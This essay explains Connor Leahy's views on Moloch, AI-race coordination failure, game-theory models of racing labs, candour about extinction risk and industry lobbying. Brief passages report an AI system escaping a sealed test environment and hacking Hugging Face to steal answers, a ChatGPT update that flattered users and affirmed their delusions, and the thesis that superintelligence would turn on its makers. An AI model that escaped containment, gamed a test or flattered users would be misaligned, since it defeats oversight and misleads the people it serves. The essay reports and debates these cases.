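# Connor Leahy on Moloch, coordination failure and civilizational sanity

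## What "Moloch" means, and who Connor Leahy is

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who now campaigns against building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. He first became known for EleutherAI, a volunteer group he founded on Discord with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. OpenAI had recently built GPT-3, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), and the volunteers wanted a version that anyone could use and study. EleutherAI's *FAQ* traces the group's start to a message of 3 July 2020 in which Leahy suggested they "give OpenAI a run for their money". Gao replied that he agreed "but unironically". By February 2022 the group had released a series of open models, including GPT-J, which was the largest open-source GPT-3-style model when it was released. EleutherAI holds that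 decisions about this technology should not be left only to the staff of a few for-profit companies.

In 2022 Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit company in London that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. According to EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the company's backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026, when it wound down and he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* says he has briefed the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore on the risk of human extinction. He has himself taken part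 in the competition he now wants to stop, at first by helping to spread the technology.

### Where the name comes from

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. It can happen without anyone being stupid or cruel. Each person does what is best for them given what the others are doing, and the result is something none of them wanted. Arms races and overfishing are standard examples.

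"Moloch" is a nickname for the competitive pressure that produces such results. It comes from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" for whatever devours people in a modern industrial city. In the *Principia Discordia*, a joke scripture in which a man complains to a goddess about the evils of society, Alexander found the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He read Ginsberg's poem as answering "Moloch". Alexander's own point was that things can stay that way without anyone keeping them so. He imagined a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving himself electric shocks, and all citizens must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to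 enforce one. Everybody hates the rules but obeys them because each expects the rest to enforce them. Alexander used the demon only as a figure of speech, to make plain how little anyone is in charge.

The essay gives fourteen examples, from sweatshops and arms races to cancer and the US Congress. In most of them, people competing for one thing can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the trade get ahead, and the others copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up about where they started relative to their rivals, but without the thing they gave up.

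One of the fourteen is a story about fish farms, which Alexander had already used in an argument against libertarianism. The full version is in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month, so with all thousand polluting, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farmers install one, the water clears, and each farm earns $700 a month.

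A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. The lake now carries the waste of one farm, and Steve earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start switching theirs off too. Once four hundred have done so, Steve earns $600, less than when all the filters were running, and the farmers who still run theirs earn $300. Steve then persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact to run their filters. Mike earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact unravels in the same way.

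Good sense does not rescue the farmers, because each gains by switching off his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 through his own pollution, leaving him $299 better off however many of his neighbours do the same. But if every farmer switches off his filter, each ends up with nothing instead of $700. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and uses force against anyone without a filter. Alexander chose fish farming because waste drifts across property lines, so dividing the lake into private plots would not help. Slate Star Codex cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery in reply to the argument that sensible farmers would keep a voluntary pact. Fishermen there heard the warnings but kept fishing because their competitors would have taken whatever they left.

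*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that making them 95% selfish would solve much of the problem. The lake example allows a rough check, if 95% selfish means that a farmer counts a dollar lost by a neighbour as five cents lost by himself. His pollution costs the other 999 farmers $999 a month, which he counts as about $50, so he still won't spend $300 on a filter. He would do so only if he counted his neighbours' dollars at about thirty cents. If the filter cost $40, he would buy it, and the lake would stay clean without a king. The objection therefore has force when restraint requires a small sacrifice, but much less when it requires a large one, as giving up the lead in a valuable technology presumably does.

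Alexander also thought that four things had so far kept competition from ruining everything: spare resources, physical limits such as the need for sleep, the fact that firms and politicians must please customers and voters, and coordination. He argued that new technology weakens the first three, and that coordination might not be strong enough on its own. In 2014 he hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to end such competition for good, which is close to the opposite of a ban on superintelligence.

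Leahy has made similar complaints about ordinary technology. In a 2026 Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he said that people had handed courtship over to dating apps that no one even likes, and that many young people now think it rude to approach a stranger in a bar. "Did we endorse that?" he asked. The puzzle resembles Alexander's, but Leahy went on to ask whether companies without democratic oversight should be making such choices at all, which is a question more about who holds power than about incentives.

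### Liv Boeree and the AI race

Liv Boeree, a British former poker champion with a degree in physics and astrophysics, has done much to popularize the idea. She was explaining it on podcasts by March 2023. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she credited Alexander as the first to describe Moloch in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. On 9 November, she brought the idea to her largest platform, TED, a conference series that publishes short talks online, with *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (Boeree, 2023).

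Her definition is narrower than Alexander's and easier to use. In *Liv Boeree*, an interview that the physician Eric Topol recorded a few weeks after the talk came out, she described a Moloch trap as the product of a competition in which short-term incentives push each person towards actions that leave everyone worse off, and too many people are involved for them to agree to go back. She also called such traps "bad short-term incentives that hurt the whole overall". Her example is a stadium crowd where a few people at the front stand up for a better view, the people behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing for the rest of the show with no better view than before.

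Boeree is not against competition when the winner's reward lines up with the good of the whole, as when carmakers compete to sell safer cars. Her example of a case where the two conflict is the beauty filter, which uses AI to improve faces in photo apps. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she described uploading a picture of herself that she liked, applying a filter, and then no longer liking the original. But more attractive pictures get more likes, which bring followers, so anyone trying to make a living as an influencer has a reason to use what she calls "beauty weapons". Once most influencers use them, nobody gains an advantage, and the filters still harm their mental health and that of their followers. Boeree believes that most women would have refused to use filters at the start if they had foreseen this result. She was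 guessing from her own experience and offered no survey, though the trap does not depend on the exact share.

In the talk, Boeree applied the same reasoning to AI companies. They compete for computing power, funding and talented staff, and the pressure to go fast squeezes out slower work such as safety testing. She argued that even a chief executive who takes the danger seriously has a reason to hurry, because if their company slows down, less careful teams will release powerful systems first. She cited the repair of the ozone layer and cuts in nuclear weapons as proof that countries have escaped such traps before. Regulation might help, she thought, but the people with the most influence were those already competing, and she wanted companies to compete over security and alignment research instead. She closed by saying that the enemy was Moloch, not any particular executive.

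Elsewhere she was less forgiving. She told Topol that the problem has two halves, the game and the mindset of the people playing it. Her example of the mindset was a remark by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, about his rivals at Google: "I want people to know we made them dance." She had also told Clearer Thinking that it often takes a small number of very self-interested people to start such a process. These statements are hard to reconcile with the end of the talk, because if particular people start the race, or enjoy it, the incentives are not solely to blame.

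When Boeree posted the talk on the EA Forum and asked for comments, a researcher in game theory and AI alignment approved of nearly all of it but criticized one point. The researcher argued that Boeree's appeal to company leaders assumes their willingness to stop playing is what matters, when a leader who tried to stop might lose the job. On this view, the problem to work on is the penalty leaders face for restraint.

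### A game with two labs

Boeree says Moloch is usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so they all defect and end up worse off than if none had. The name comes from a story about two prisoners under pressure to inform on each other, where defecting means informing.

The same game applies to two AI labs. Each lab can hold back, taking the time to test its systems properly, or it can race. The points represent how good the result is for that lab, all things considered. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Leahy.

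| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Lab A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither can fix this alone, because a lab that stops while the other continues drops from 1 to 0.

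A promise does not help by itself. If Lab B promises to hold back and Lab A believes it, Lab A still prefers the 5 points from racing to the 3 from holding back. Even complete trust would not remove the reason to race if the labs care only about these points. This result assumes that each lab prefers winning alone to both labs being careful. People who expected a reckless win to kill them too would give that outcome far fewer than 5 points.

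Game theorists usually name four ways out:

- With a binding agreement, which takes effect only if both labs sign and which neither can then leave, the choice shrinks to 3 each or 1 each, and both sign.
- With outside enforcement, a government or other authority does the work of the King of the Lake, and any certain penalty of more than 2 points for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other lab does.
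- With changed payoffs, holding back becomes worth more in itself, for instance because customers will pay extra for well-tested systems, and here too a bonus of more than 2 points is enough.
- With repeated play, a lab that races today gains 2 points once but loses 2 in every later round if its rival answers by racing from then on, so restraint pays as long as another round is more likely than not.

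Each of these depends on somebody being able to tell who is racing. Boeree's example for Clearer Thinking was doping at the Olympics. An athlete may think that any given rival has only a 5% chance of cheating, but among 30 such rivals the chance that at least one cheats is about 79%, and that thought makes it easy for the athlete to justify cheating too. She said the race to build human-level AI began with Google DeepMind alone and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then joined, so each company now has more rivals to watch.

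## Are AI companies trapped by competition, or choosing to race?

In the two-lab game, both labs race because racing pays, whatever the people running them are like. It is a short step from there to the view that nobody in particular is to blame. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Leahy defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do on a computer. Each expects to gain by getting there first.
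2. If one company stops, the others carry on, so its sacrifice achieves nothing.
3. A chief executive who tries to stop anyway will lose the job to somebody who won't.
4. The race would therefore go on whoever was in charge.
5. So the people in charge are not to blame, and anyone who wants the race to end should change the rules.

The last step needs the extra assumption that people are not to blame for something that would have happened without them. The motto of Boeree's podcast, Win-Win, is close to this conclusion: "Don't hate the players, change the game!" Leahy accepts much of the description of how companies behave and also wants the rules changed, but he does not accept that competition excuses the players.

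### "No adults in the room"

Leahy thinks the world goes wrong without anyone being in control, which is essentially what Alexander calls Moloch. In June 2025 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that people find it comforting to believe in an evil cabal because then at least somebody is in control. He doubted that even the people at the social media companies were winning, since he supposed that their own children were getting addicted too.

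He also compares much of the harm from AI to pollution, because it falls on people other than the company that causes it. An update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, once made it agree with almost anything its users said. Leahy said that on the same day he began to get about ten times as many emails from people with delusions, with screenshots of the chatbot telling them they were right. Like the fish farmers, the company benefited, in its case from more engaged users, while other people were harmed. He doubted that AI or social networks would be profitable if companies had to pay for such harm.

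Hagens then argued that a chief executive who suddenly wanted to do right by future generations would lose the job, because shareholders would bring in someone who maximized profits, and that the same was true at AI companies. Leahy agreed and added that this process, not humanity, was building superintelligence. That was his deeper reason for expecting it to be unkind to people.

Leahy also agreed with Hagens that although the situation is in a sense no one's fault, it becomes everyone's responsibility once they understand it. Without that point, the exchange would make Leahy sound much like Boeree at the end of her TED talk. By that standard, the heads of AI companies share the responsibility, since they presumably understand the situation better than most.

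### "A fake answer"

Hagens later raised the usual excuse. He said the executives surely know the risk, but if they quit to grow potatoes and write poetry, other companies would pursue AGI anyway.

Leahy called this "a fake answer". He took Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as his example. Altman is rich, charismatic and very well connected. He could lobby politicians for a slowdown, found new organizations, or tell every journalist who would listen that the race has to stop. Failing that, he could at least avoid making the race worse. Leahy said he didn't know whether Altman could end the race single-handedly, but that Altman could obviously do something about it.

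This fits with what he had just accepted about chief executives. An executive fired by shareholders keeps his fame, his money and most of his contacts, which Leahy wanted Altman to use. The threat of dismissal may explain why an executive cannot stop the company from the inside, but it is a poor excuse for keeping quiet.

Leahy's account of the executives' motives is much harder to fit with the idea that the race has no villains. He said the main driver was "status and power". As evidence, he pointed to their blog posts from ten years earlier, when they already wanted to build AI and create a utopia with it. In his view, powerful people often pretend to be oppressed so they can do what they already wanted to do. Later in the conversation, he said the people determined to build these systems were a very small group of "quite sociopathic people", especially in San Francisco.

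Leahy's evidence for sociopathy is weaker than his evidence for ambition, and consists mostly of the gambles these people accept. He had met people in San Francisco who put the chance that AI kills everybody at 10% and thought the other 90% made the risk worthwhile. He also recalled Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a 20% chance of things going badly, possibly as badly as extinction. Leahy called those worse odds than Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death. But someone who isn't a sociopath might accept such odds because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that the race will go on without him and that his own lab will run it a little more safely.

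The old blogs have a similar limit. They suggest that the founders already wanted to build AGI when they had few rivals, but not that they wanted to build it this fast. Ambition could explain why they entered the race, and competition why they now cut safety testing short. Leahy also cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had said in a report on one of its models that it was aiming for superintelligence. That shows how openly companies now declare the goal, but it is little evidence of motive, because a latecomer drawn in by its rivals would declare the same thing.

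Leahy had been kinder two years earlier. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he said he knew many people at OpenAI, and that they were brilliant and trying to make well-controlled systems. He blamed ChatGPT's lapses on an unsolved scientific problem, not negligence. He may have been talking about engineers then and company heads in 2025, so the difference doesn't clearly show that he changed his mind.

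Leahy was already blunt in 2023 about the excuse that incentives force people to build AGI. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked him about a campaigner who had been telling AGI builders on Twitter to stop, Leahy agreed with the campaigner. He recalled an essay whose title he half remembered as "The problem isn't the incentives, it's you". Then he mocked people who say that their incentives leave them no choice: "you can just not do it."

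He called that excuse "cope", slang for a belief people adopt because the truth is harder to bear. In 2025 he used the same word for belief in an evil cabal. The two theories are opposites, since only the cabal theory puts anyone in charge, but both give the people who believe them a reason not to act.

Leahy blames some people more than others. He told Hagens that using an AI tool is a small wrong, not much worse than using social media, and he accepted a comparison with taking a flight. He had sympathy for people who do something "not so great" because they need the paycheck and have no other way to get one. That sympathy can't extend to many engineers at the leading labs, who could presumably find well-paid work elsewhere, and he said it did not extend to the men who run the labs.

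### If one lab stops

If Altman took Leahy's advice and closed OpenAI tomorrow, its customers would switch to Google or Anthropic, many of its researchers would find jobs there, and the race would continue. The new leaders might even be less careful. This is the best reason to doubt that blaming individuals achieves much, and Leahy has some experience of this problem himself.

AutoGPT, a program that became popular in 2023, runs OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a loop. The user types in a goal, the model breaks it into smaller tasks, and the program carries out the first one, for instance by searching the web. The program then feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. When Leahy told it to do some impressive science, it searched for promising fields, settled on cancer research, saved a note to its memory and began trying to read papers. He thought AutoGPT was too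 primitive to be dangerous, but he expected systems of this type to end the world.

He told Clearer Thinking that it had been clear to him since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that language models could reason in this general way. He had worried for years about people putting them in such a loop, and had mostly kept quiet about it. Other people built the loop anyway and released it to the public, with "make as much money as possible" as the example goal. "Joke's on me," he said. His silence may have delayed the loop a little, but it didn't stop people from building it.

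So Leahy has good reason to know that one person's restraint is not enough, and he did not claim it was. In the same interview he said that coordination is hard and that the companies "cannot coordinate amongst each other to stop this", and he concluded that governments have to stop them. He said that if a company believes its work has a 10% or 20% chance of wiping out humanity and carries on, somebody should take away its keys, as we do with a drunk driver.

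The comparison helps explain how he can blame the builders and also call for regulation. No court would excuse a drunk driver just because many others were driving drunk that night. People also pay for police, because blame alone does not keep drunk drivers off the road.

Leahy told Hagens that if 90% of the world's people said they didn't care about safety and wanted to go ahead anyway, he would disagree but would find the situation much more acceptable morally. This suggests he objects partly because a few people are imposing a risk on everyone else without asking. An AI company can't answer that objection by saying a competitor would impose the same risk, since the public hasn't agreed to that either.

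Leahy thinks an exit has some value even if it only slows the race. He said on The Great Simplification that the most important thing is to buy time, and guessed that a ban might buy 20 years at most. How much time a single company could buy by stopping depends on how close its rivals are. Leahy said that a second tier of companies was gaining ground, some of them outside the United States, so the excuse that others will carry on has probably become more accurate over the years. The excuse was weakest at the start, because the first company to race had no rivals already racing. Leahy, like Boeree, traces the race to DeepMind.

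Some people would say the main reason to stay in the race is that a careful lab at the front makes a good outcome more likely. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. But a well-funded new competitor also makes everyone else hurry, and if that raises the risk by one point, it cancels that gain. I know of no measurement that shows which effect is larger.

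Leahy's answer would not depend on the arithmetic, because he thinks no lab knows how to control a superintelligence. Even if one did, he said he would trust no person, group or ethical principle with that much power. If he is right, it matters much less which lab builds one first.

In practice, Leahy and Boeree both want to change the game. Leahy told Hagens that the top priority was to stop the builders through lawful legislation, as with chemical companies that polluted rivers. He was not asking anyone to hate them. He and Boeree differ more over what to expect from the companies. If competition traps the companies, they should welcome a rule that also binds all their rivals, just as both labs in the game would sign a binding agreement. If their leaders want to build superintelligence for its own sake, they will resist even a rule that binds everybody. Companies' lobbying is therefore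 probably better evidence of their motives than their founders' blog posts, though a company might oppose a national law only because it expects foreign rivals to ignore it.

### Conjecture's attempt to sell safety

Leahy has taken part in this competition himself. According to the EA Forum entry, Conjecture's venture investors also included Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Venture investors generally expect a large return, so the company would eventually need something to sell.

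It began with research into what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. By June 2023 its main technical project was "cognitive emulation", or CoEm, which Leahy explained to Greenberg with an example. Suppose someone who can't write code asks GPT-4 for a program. He can't tell whether the program does what he asked. He can ask GPT-4 to explain itself, but it may well give a different explanation the next time, and both may be unrelated to how it produced the code. A CoEm system would produce the program along with a record of the reasoning that led to it, and the user could check any step.

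Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works that way. He doesn't know how his own computer works, but the thousands of people who built it had to explain their parts to one another, so with enough effort he could trace the whole chain of explanations. CoEm systems would solve problems only in ways that people could follow.

The company tried to turn this into a selling point. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares language models to engines and CoEm to an airplane, and says the Wright brothers succeeded because they worked on control before power. It adds that businesses want models that behave predictably. In terms of the two-lab game, Conjecture was trying to change the payoffs by finding customers who would pay extra for predictability.

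Leahy had already described the flaw in this plan when he told Greenberg that a CoEm system would not be aligned. If someone asked it to shoot them in the foot, it would take off the whole leg. He also expected that breaking the system's safety guarantees would often make it more powerful, so its users would face the same temptation Steve did with his filter, with far more to gain. Anyone with a copy could put it in an AutoGPT-style loop and tell it to invent some dangerous technology.

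For this reason he wanted such systems kept under the kind of security that protects state secrets, and he begged researchers to stop publishing their work. He said that if a system like this became open source, everyone would die. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, which released open models. Those models were far weaker than the systems he now had in mind, but his position had still changed a great deal in three years.

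Conjecture also built models. In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, a post from February 2024, Leahy wrote that the company had grown from seven people to 20 and had built state-of-the-art language models. He could reply that CoEm was meant to stay at roughly human level and that he was not racing to superintelligence. Still, the case for Conjecture was similar to the one that careful people at larger labs make for their own work, which is that powerful AI seemed to be coming soon and it would be better if someone found a way to build it under control.

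Over the same period he worked increasingly on politics. He told Greenberg that Conjecture had done little policy work at first, but that by mid-2023 he was spending much of his time talking to politicians, journalists and the public. In 2024 he and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, which they described as a collection of the main arguments behind their view of the AGI race. Conjecture was still publishing a roadmap for its software that December. In June 2025 he told Hagens that he had become much more pessimistic about technical alignment work, which he thought was possible but "extremely expensive and slow". In March 2026 he announced Conjecture's closure and his move to ControlAI.

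What Leahy told Hagens fits two explanations of Conjecture's closure equally well. One is that competition beat the company, because its method was too slow only by a deadline that faster companies were setting. The other, simpler explanation is that the problem was very hard and a company of about 20 people lacked the resources to solve it. The closure is also a poor test of whether other labs would replace one that stops, because Conjecture was never close to the front. Leahy did end up doing roughly what he says Altman should do, which is to stop building and lobby for a halt, though he surely gave up much less than Altman would as head of OpenAI.

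## Civilizational sanity: shared beliefs, honest speech and working institutions

Leahy's move into lobbying rests on his belief that politicians and the public are missing something. He attributes the AI race partly to competition and partly to societies' inability to coordinate against a danger that most people either don't see or won't talk about. The second problem concerns epistemics, the way a person or society forms, checks and shares its beliefs. "Civilizational sanity" here means a society's ability to notice a danger, speak truthfully about it and act on it, an ability Leahy thinks is missing. His own phrase, in a 2023 essay, was "a saner world".

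### How a belief can change the game

In the two-lab game, each lab did better by racing, whatever the other did, but the payoffs left out the chance that a race ruins the winner too. Suppose that if either lab races, both get −100 with probability p. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are only illustrative.

When its rival holds back, a lab that races now gets 5 if all goes well and −100 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, racing averages 5 − 105p, while holding back gets the lab 3. Racing is better only if 5 − 105p > 3, which means p must be below about 1.9%. Above that, if both labs are holding back, neither gains by starting to race.

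A lab whose rival is already racing faces a different choice, because the risk of disaster is there whatever it does. It averages 1 − 101p if it joins in and −100p if it doesn't, and joining in is slightly better for any p below 100%. With p at 10%, the payoffs are:

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −10, B gets −5.5 |
| Lab A races | A gets −5.5, B gets −10 | A gets −9.1, B gets −9.1 |

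Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, which is far worse for both. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the obstacle is a lack of trust rather than a temptation to defect.

How much trust the labs need depends on p. If p is 2%, a lab should hold back only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will too. If p is 5%, it needs to be only 23% sure, and if p is 10%, a little under 10% sure. So a lab that puts the risk at 10% should hold back even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

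Each lab has to guess what the other believes. Suppose both put the risk at 10%, but Lab A thinks that Lab B puts it at 1%. A lab that believed 1% would race regardless, so Lab A expects a race and joins it. Even if Lab A learns the truth, it will still expect Lab B to race if it suspects that Lab B has the same mistaken idea about Lab A. Common knowledge removes this doubt at every level, because everyone knows what the labs believe, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement can create common knowledge because the people who hear it also know that the others have heard it. The labs could still end up in a race, but not because they misjudged each other's beliefs about the risk.

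Trust is harder to establish among more labs. If ten labs are each 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%. But the example assumes that a second lab racing doesn't add to the danger. If p is 10% with one lab racing and 11% with two, a lab does slightly better by holding back even when its rival races.

### "An adversary"

The title of an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, summarizes Leahy's view of the danger. A few days later, Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, described an interview in which Leahy argued that superintelligence would destroy any nation that built it, so it did not matter which one built it first. By Ashby's account, he compared the race to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side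 can attack without being destroyed too. In 2025, Leahy had said on The Great Simplification that many people thought whoever built a superintelligence could tell it what to do and rule the world, but that he didn't think this was true.

If he is right, p is 100% once anyone succeeds. Even a lab whose rival is racing then gets −100 whether or not it joins in, so nobody is trapped. People race only because they are wrong about what they are building, and convincing them of that would be enough to stop the race. Much of Leahy's argument therefore depends on the adversary claim, which makes the half about beliefs more important than the half about competition.

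It also offers an answer to a common objection to any halt. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* argues that a halt requires every powerful group to lose ground to those who "stealth-defect", and so produces a covert arms race. A group that expected its own superintelligence to kill it would have no reason to cheat. But the objection returns if even one capable group doesn't believe this.

Others who take the danger seriously are less certain than Leahy. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) come close to his certainty in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. If "very likely" means 90% each time, the probability of those two steps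 together is 81%.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is less pessimistic. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

Odds like Christiano's are far above 1.9%, so the stag hunt holds even if Leahy is wrong about the adversary. His further claim that no builder can be an exception does depend on his being right about the adversary. A government that thought it had a 60% chance of controlling superintelligence and its rival had 30% would have a reason to build it first, and warning that government about the danger might only make it hurry.

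Leahy's recent evidence doesn't settle this. According to Ashby's summary, Leahy described an OpenAI test in which an AI system broke out of a sealed computer environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" on Democracy Now!. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disagreed. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she called talk of machines gone rogue the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. OpenAI was testing how well its product could hack. The break-out is good evidence that a leading lab failed to contain its own system, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

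### Antimemes

Leahy said on the podcast The Inside View in 2022 that more people don't share his belief because some ideas are "antimemes", which by their nature resist being remembered or spread. He did not coin the word. The reading list for *Nadia Asparouhova*, an Infinite Loops podcast interview with the writer of a book on antimemes, includes qntm's novel *There Is No Antimemetics Division*.

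A meme, in the older sense, is an idea that spreads by being copied from person to person. As an example, Leahy told Modern CTO that South Korea had almost no anorexia until American psychiatrists campaigned to warn people about it in the 1980s and 1990s. (Leahy may have misremembered the country, since the best-known case of this kind, which the psychiatrist Sing Lee studied, is from Hong Kong.) An antimeme is an idea that tends not to spread. Leahy said in 2022 that most antimemes are boring, while others are unflattering truths, which people are very good at shutting out to protect their egos. Stating an antimeme plainly doesn't work, so a speaker has to convey it indirectly, through fables and stories. Leahy thought that much of the value of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, lay in noticing such ideas.

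The idea of an antimeme might apply to AI, because the danger is abstract and, for people who build AI for a living, unflattering. But the word covers both ideas that people find dull and ideas that they understand but would rather not accept, and these call for different remedies. It also makes disagreement hard to learn from, because when a listener dismisses a warning, the warning may be an antimeme or may just be wrong.

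A year later, in 2023, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, his co-founder at Conjecture, wrote that the extinction risk was going mainstream and that people could now talk about it without seeming like weirdos. They complained instead about people who had understood the risk but kept quiet.

### The case for saying it out loud

Leahy and Alfour made that complaint in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had talked to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting AGI development, and kept meeting people who wanted a halt but thought it impossible. These people pushed for weaker measures and hid their real view to avoid sounding extreme. To those who blamed the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as respectable, Leahy and Alfour replied, "YOU ARE the Overton window." They called hiding this view lying, because they think people who hide a belief in a way that predictably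 misleads others are lying, whatever their intentions.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful models as long as it meets certain safety conditions. ARC had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour, who accused Christiano of "the loudest silence", said such language made a halt look like a fringe demand and that companies in the race used it against them.

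Leahy and Alfour also set out how honesty was supposed to lead to coordination. First, ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy would declare that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the labs would then say the same, followed by the lab leaders who agreed. After that, they would all coordinate against the organizations still racing. The early steps are a way to make this view common knowledge. Leahy and Alfour said that many lab leaders already held it but kept quiet because saying so would hurt them in the race. If that is true, competition gives these leaders a reason to hide a belief that could end the race if they stated it openly.

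Speaking up is also a stag hunt. Leahy and Alfour admitted that anyone who starts being honest in public will "suffer a personal hit in the short term", but each person who joins in makes that hit smaller for the next. One reader observed that a 10% chance of extinction sounds much less odd coming from 50 people at well-known institutions than from Yudkowsky alone.

Many readers liked the conclusion better than the argument. One EA Forum commenter replied to Leahy and Alfour that hardly anyone uses the word "lie" that way, and that it isn't dishonest to campaign for your second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage, the commenter said, can push for $15 as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Alfour replied to such readers in *On lies and liars*. One had argued that because witnesses must swear to tell "the whole truth" and not just the truth, leaving things out isn't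 lying. The oath supports Alfour's side at least as well, since courts ask for the whole truth because omissions mislead.

A more damaging reply was that many of those accused of lying about the need for a halt didn't think the world needed one. One critic of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought that responsible scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. The critic said that many of the people under attack also expected measures short of a pause to bring it below 10%. Another reader would happily press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but saw no great need to make everyone say so in public.

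A third reader, who had interviewed AI policy staff while assessing a grant, described why people in Washington hold back their real concerns about AI. Some advisers fear an AI takeover most but talk to officials about AI-designed bioweapons, because that concern is easier to defend. They also worry that clumsy newcomers will "poison the well". If amateurs pitch a good idea badly, an official may see its merits and still drop it, knowing that colleagues heard the same pitch and are laughing at it, so common knowledge can discourage candour. The reader thought it sad that nearly everyone able to give a serious warning chose not to, but didn't call the advisers liars.

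Later events partly support Leahy and Alfour. In July 2026, as Democracy Now! reported, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. In November Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, told Patel that the labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. So people inside the field can say such things without losing their standing. But neither the signatories nor Christiano called for the full halt proposed in the 2023 essay, and the companies are still competing. It may now be common knowledge that many AI researchers are worried, but it is not yet common knowledge that they would stop if the others did.

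### Are governments uninformed?

Honest public speech also has to reach lawmakers. In June 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC's programme Four Corners investigated the AI race and followed the money and influence behind it, according to TV Blackbox's *AI's rapid rise under the microscope on FOUR CORNERS* (2026). Leahy claimed on the programme that industry spending keeps governments uninformed.

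Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a US political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Much of the money came from investors and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies bend regulation to their interests, and found that shaping public narratives about AI was among the most common methods. The companies often argued that regulation stifles innovation. But political spending doesn't always work. By October 2026 the fund had reported a quarter with no new donations, and groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of election money themselves.

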